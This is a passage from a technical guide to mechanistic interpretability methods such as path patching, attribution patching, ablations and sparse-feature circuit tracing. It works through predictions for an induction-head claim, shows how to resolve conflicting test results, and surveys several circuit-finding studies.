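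Every patch on the same prompt pair can share the clean and corrupted runs. Testing an edge then takes one more forward pass if the experimenter can calculate the receiver's altered input directly from stored activations. Path patching as Wang and colleagues ran it takes two more, because it needs a separate pass to find the receiver's altered query, key or value.

The table leaves out the compute needed to find features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training each sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small took about 20 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU. That training time is a good reason to leave feature edits until the earlier steps have narrowed the search to a few layers.

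The controls in step 7 depend on the claim. If the claim is about the average effect of single heads, the experimenter can draw 1,000 random sets from the effects measured for all heads, as Huang did, without running the model again for each set. If the claim is about removing several heads together, the experimenter has to run the model separately for each random set. Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, and random features should be about as active as the named one.

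### What the induction claim predicts

The results in this part are predictions, apart from one feature edit that Kamath and colleagues carried out. The most specific test patches one input of the later head at a time, taking it from each corrupted run in turn. If several heads have the same role, the patch has to cover all of them. The table gives the answer the claim predicts:

| Source of the patch | Keys only | Query only | Values only |
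|---|---|---|---|
| Titles exchanged | Emma | Sally | Sally |
| Last word replaced | Sally | Emma | Sally |
| Names exchanged | Sally | Sally | Emma |

Other explanations predict different test results. Suppose an MLP at each name combines it with its title, and the later head attends equally to both names and copies the MLP's output. Exchanging the titles would then change the answer through the values, and patching the keys would have no effect.

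Alternatively, an earlier induction head may already have brought "Sally" to the last token, and the later head may attend to "Sally" because its query now contains that name. Patching the query from the run with exchanged titles would then change the answer, even though the last word is "Aunt" in both runs. This is plausible in a large model with many induction heads in series.

Patching the key at only one name should shift attention less than patching the keys at both. Suppose a name whose mark matches the query gets a score of 4 and the other gets 0. In the clean run, "Sally" receives 98.2% of the attention. Patching the key at "Sally" lowers its score to 0, so each name receives 50%. "Emma" receives 98.2% only if the keys at both names are patched. A tie after the single patch is therefore consistent with the claim.

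The other tests give these predictions. The first four rows use the prompt with exchanged titles as the corrupted one.

| Test | Prediction | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate for the earlier head's edge into the later head's key | A high score | Nothing by itself, since the later head may be saturated |
| Exact patch of that edge at both names | Attention moves to "Emma" and L falls | Attention stays on "Sally", even with the same edge from similar heads also patched |
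| Exact patch of the earlier head's edge into the later head's value | Almost no change | A large fall in L |
| Patch of the later head's output | L falls | Almost no change, even with possible backup heads also patched |
| Removing the mark from the later head's key at "Sally" | Attention to "Sally" falls | No change, or an equal change from a random feature |
| Removing the mark from the later head's value input | Almost no change | A large fall in L |
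| Held-out titles and names | The same results | Effects no larger than those of matched random controls |

The result of Kamath and colleagues' edit in the QK circuit agrees with the prediction for removing the mark from the key. However, they used the original prompt with one name and edited many heads together. Their result supports the key route but does not confirm the other links in this version of the claim.

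It also suggests a test of the claim's content. The edited feature marks the names of aunts and uncles, whereas the claim describes a mark for the word "Aunt". To tell these apart, an experimenter could use a prompt containing "Aunt Robin and Uncle Alex". A mark for "Aunt" would still favour "Robin", but a mark for any aunt or uncle would favour neither name. If the model answered "Robin", and removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from both keys left that preference intact, the claim would need another feature to explain the choice.

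Some failures should narrow the claim instead of refuting it. If all the predictions hold for family titles but fail for "Lake" and "Mount", the experimenter has evidence for a mechanism that handles family names, but not for a general induction head. The held-out set therefore has to include the range of text the claim covers, as well as new names in the same sentence.

### When two tests disagree

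Contradictory results often mean that two tests measured different effects. The table lists common conflicts and a follow-up test for each.

| Conflicting results | Likely cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A feature edit has no effect with frozen attention but a large one with live attention | The feature changes where heads attend | Edit the feature only in queries or keys, then replay the resulting pattern |
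| A head's output has a large effect, but each edge into the head has a small one | Several senders provide the same signal, or the head is saturated | Patch the edges together |
| An edge has a high gradient score but no exact effect | The gradient is steep in the clean run but levels off or reverses along the patch | Accept the exact result for this patch |
| An edge has a low gradient score but a large exact effect | The softmax is saturated in the clean run | Recompute the softmax, or estimate from the corrupted run |
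| Patching one component changes the answer, but ablating it does not | Other components carry the same signal | Ablate them together |
| Ablating a component changes the answer, but patching it does not | It handles something both prompts share, or the ablation damages the model | Use another corrupted prompt and mean ablation |
| Attention moves, but the answer stays the same | The positions hold similar values, or later components compensate | Compare the values, then freeze the later components |
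| Pattern-only and value-only patches do little, but an output patch does a lot | The effect needs both changes together | Report the interaction |

A theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* addresses cases where patching and ablation appear to conflict. Suppose a component's output depends on whether its total input is above 1, and three senders each contribute 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching any one of them into the corrupted run raises the total from 0 to 2 and changes the output. Ablating one in the clean run only lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the output stays the same. The two results are compatible because each sender is sufficient by itself and none is necessary.

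#### Gradients with the wrong sign

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that gradient estimates from attribution patching conflicted with exact patching results in models that control robots from images and written instructions. For π0.5, one of the two models, the estimates and the exact effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.089). When the researchers changed directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but exact patching found a negative effect.

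For the other types of change, the estimates followed the exact effects fairly well in early layers and increasingly underestimated them in later ones. Some estimates were therefore still useful despite the low overall correlation, but an experimenter can't assume that a gradient method validated on one model will work on another. A few exact patches spread across layers and types of change would show whether it does before a study relied on it for screening.

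#### A patch that removes the problem

A successful patch can also mislead us about what a component does. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples contradict one another. Suppose early heads carry information about the contradiction and later heads settle on an answer. Replacing the early heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the contradiction restores the answer, because the later heads no longer have a contradiction to resolve.

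The paper calls such results false positives when the aim is to find the heads that resolve the conflict. It instead ranks heads by their direct contribution to the answer's logit. This avoids the false positives but would miss a head that resolves the conflict by changing where another head attends. The early heads are still real causes of the wrong answer, but it is a mistake to label them as resolving the conflict when the patch shows only that their signal matters.

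#### Checking that an edit did something

Several tests that find no effect may all have failed in the same way. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined this possibility in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers zeroed heads that seemed to track gene regulation, replaced the attention patterns of such heads with uniform ones, and zeroed MLP outputs in one or three layers. The model's score for predicting the results of gene perturbations hardly changed. It was 0.703 or 0.704 after the attention replacement and 0.704 after the MLP ablations.

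All the interventions changed the model's internal vectors. Intervening on heads selected for their match to known gene regulation also changed the model's logits 23 times as much as intervening on random heads did. The researchers attribute the unchanged score to redundancy. Alternatively, the score may not have reflected the change, because it depends only on how the model ranks genes. Combining ablations would test for redundancy, and using a continuous measure would test whether the score was too insensitive.

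### Why node and edge scores don't add up

A study that patches heads and edges measures some effects more than once. Suppose that exchanging the titles in the induction example lowers L from 3 to −3, and that patching individual parts gives these results:

| Patched part | Fall in L |
|---|---|
| Earlier head's output | 4.0 |
| Earlier head's edge into the later head's key | 3.5 |
| Later head's output | 4.5 |

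The three numbers add up to 12, twice the whole change. Each patch disrupts mostly the same signal at a different point, so the sum doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the experimenter has explained. Comparing the numbers is still reasonable. Patching the edge alone has most of the effect of patching the earlier head's whole output, so this connection is a plausible main route.

Components at the same depth can also interact. To second order, the effect of patching components i and j together is

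effect(i and j) ≈ effect(i) + effect(j) + δᵢᵀ · Hᵢⱼ · δⱼ

where δᵢ and δⱼ are the changes in the two outputs and Hᵢⱼ contains the mixed second derivatives of L. Zhang and Wang omit the last term because they estimate the effects of single components, and they point out that measuring it for every pair would take a number of calculations that grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. To find the joint effect of a circuit, an experimenter has to patch its parts in the same run.

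### Studies that combine features with attention

Few studies run the whole procedure on one behaviour. Sun and colleagues came close in their study of persuasion, intervening on successive links between the appeal and the answer. Three other projects combine several kinds of analysis, but mostly calculate contributions instead of testing how each feature affects attention.

#### Hierarchical attribution

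Ge and colleagues analysed GPT-2 small in two stages. They first replaced the MLPs with transcoders, used sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, and held attention fixed. This let them trace an output back through features in one forward and one backward pass. They then chose important attention scores in the resulting graph and split each into pairs of query-side and key-side features. The process can continue backwards from those features.

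Hierarchical attribution prunes the graph by removing weak features during the backward pass. Suppose that feature A contributes 0.3 to the output through B and 0.15 through C, and that another input to B contributes −0.25. B's own score is then 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, ordinary attribution removes B only after scoring every feature, so A keeps a score of 0.45 even though its route through B is gone. Hierarchical attribution stops at B and gives A a score of 0.15, its contribution through C. On 20 IOI prompts, its graphs recovered more of the output than ordinary attribution's graphs of the same size.

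One of their examples closely resembles the induction claim. The text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM" repeats "Web" followed by "M". Ge and colleagues examined a feature that is active at the second "Web" and promotes "M":

- On the value side, one feature for "M" supplied 35% of this feature's activation, and seven others supplied another 33%. Most of this passed through one induction head in layer 5.
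- On the query and key sides, the largest contributions to that head's attention score came from "Web" features paired with features for a token that follows "Web".
- Most of the information that "Web" came before "M" arrived through a head in layer 2 that attends to the previous token.

The three findings match the value, query and key links in the induction claim. They are contributions calculated on one text, so they don't show that removing the mark would move the layer 5 head's attention. Ge and colleagues argue that their evaluation avoids self-repair because it doesn't intervene in the forward pass. For the same reason, it can't show what the model would do without a feature.

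The method also showed that the same heads in IOI used different features depending on which name came first, which patching whole heads had missed. When the indirect object came second, the name movers attended to it partly because of a feature for an item that follows "and". Franco and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion using directions from the heads' weights. Because the two methods make different assumptions, their agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from an error in the autoencoders.

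#### Sparse attention and transcoder graphs

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, made attention easier to trace by changing the model. They gave each pair of query and key positions a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that the gate opens is σ(qᵀk), where q and k are the query and key and σ is the logistic function. Each gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight by 1 or 0. Further training then reduces the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit:

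minimise Σ (expected number of open gates), subject to loss ≤ τ

The loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo-7B. Only 0.22% of the attention connections remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B.

Draye and colleagues then used patching to find circuits, ranking components by their individual effects and keeping enough to preserve 90% of the logit difference. For a copying task in GPT-2, this took nine heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. For each model, they tried replacing the excluded components with zeros and with average values, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the ratios depend partly on that choice.

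They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and measured how much of each edge between features passed through a particular head:

head's share = edge − edge with that head blocked

This avoids listing every chain of heads between two distant features. In ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. Computing the attribution shares for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate's share is exactly zero.

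The shares can overlap. If an edge with a score of 1.0 passes entirely through head A and then head B, blocking either head removes it, so both get a share of 1.0. The total of 2.0 counts one route twice, as does the sum of node and edge scores.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection from features for "large" to the logit of "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. In the sparse model, the heads' queries depended mainly on features for bracketed text, and their keys on features for "opposite" and "large".

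Draye and colleagues describe this as consistent with Kamath and colleagues' account of opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both accounts, information about "opposite" helps direct attention, but in Haiku it affected the answer through the query. The models and prompts differ, so both accounts may be right. The comparison shows why an explanation should state the route by which a feature affects the answer, as well as the feature itself.

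Sparse training could also have changed the mechanism. Similar loss and benchmark scores show that the two models perform about equally well, but not that they use the same heads in the same way. The sparse circuit is therefore a source of hypotheses about the original model. Editing the proposed features in the original model's queries and keys would test those hypotheses.

#### UNPACK

UNPACK (Chen et al., *Every Component Is a Lookup*) traces a prediction back through queries, keys and values in a single forward pass. It first divides a head's credit among the source positions according to what the head copied from each. It then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value, and divides each share among the earlier components that contributed to that input.

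UNPACK can therefore rank the senders into a head's key, but the equal thirds prevent it from measuring whether the attention pattern or the values matter more. Comparing those two still requires separate patches.

Chen and colleagues compared a related score with the effect of ablation in five Pythia models. The score adds up a component's influence on attention scores through the keys of all later heads. To ablate the component, they subtracted its output from the input to every later attention layer and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and this worsening averaged 0.72 to 0.86. A similar comparison for MLP inputs gave 0.86 to 0.96.

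These correlations are strong, but the attention test removes a component from queries, keys and values together, so it supports the ranking of components without showing that their effects passed through the keys.

The comparison with path patching does separate the routes into a head's queries, keys and values. On IOI, UNPACK ranked duplicate token heads first and induction heads second among the senders into the S-inhibition heads' values. Previous token heads had a median rank of 3 among senders into the induction heads' keys and appeared there on 98% of attempts. For the induction heads' queries, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared on 36% of attempts. This matches the claim that previous token heads feed into induction heads through their keys.

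A second comparison, with the known greater-than circuit, was more lenient. For each of four published connections, Chen and colleagues recorded only the rank of the highest-ranked sender in the named group. After they excluded the first layer, all four ranks were in the top four. But for one MLP that supposedly reads from six heads, the heads ranked anywhere from 2 to 31, so UNPACK found at least one important member of that group but did not recover the whole group.

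The clearest disagreement with causal tests was in the first layer, whose heads received high credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the IOI prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats. Without the repeated name, one S-inhibition head's share of the credit into the name movers fell by 59%, and one duplicate token head's share of the credit into the S-inhibition heads fell by 95%. First-layer heads still appeared in nearly every ranking, and the researchers compare this to a constant bias.

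This control can identify components that contribute regardless of the task, but it can't rule them out as causes. Two of the first-layer heads that kept their high ranks belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. A head can contribute equally on both prompts while sending different information. Patching its output from one prompt into the other would test whether that difference affects the answer.
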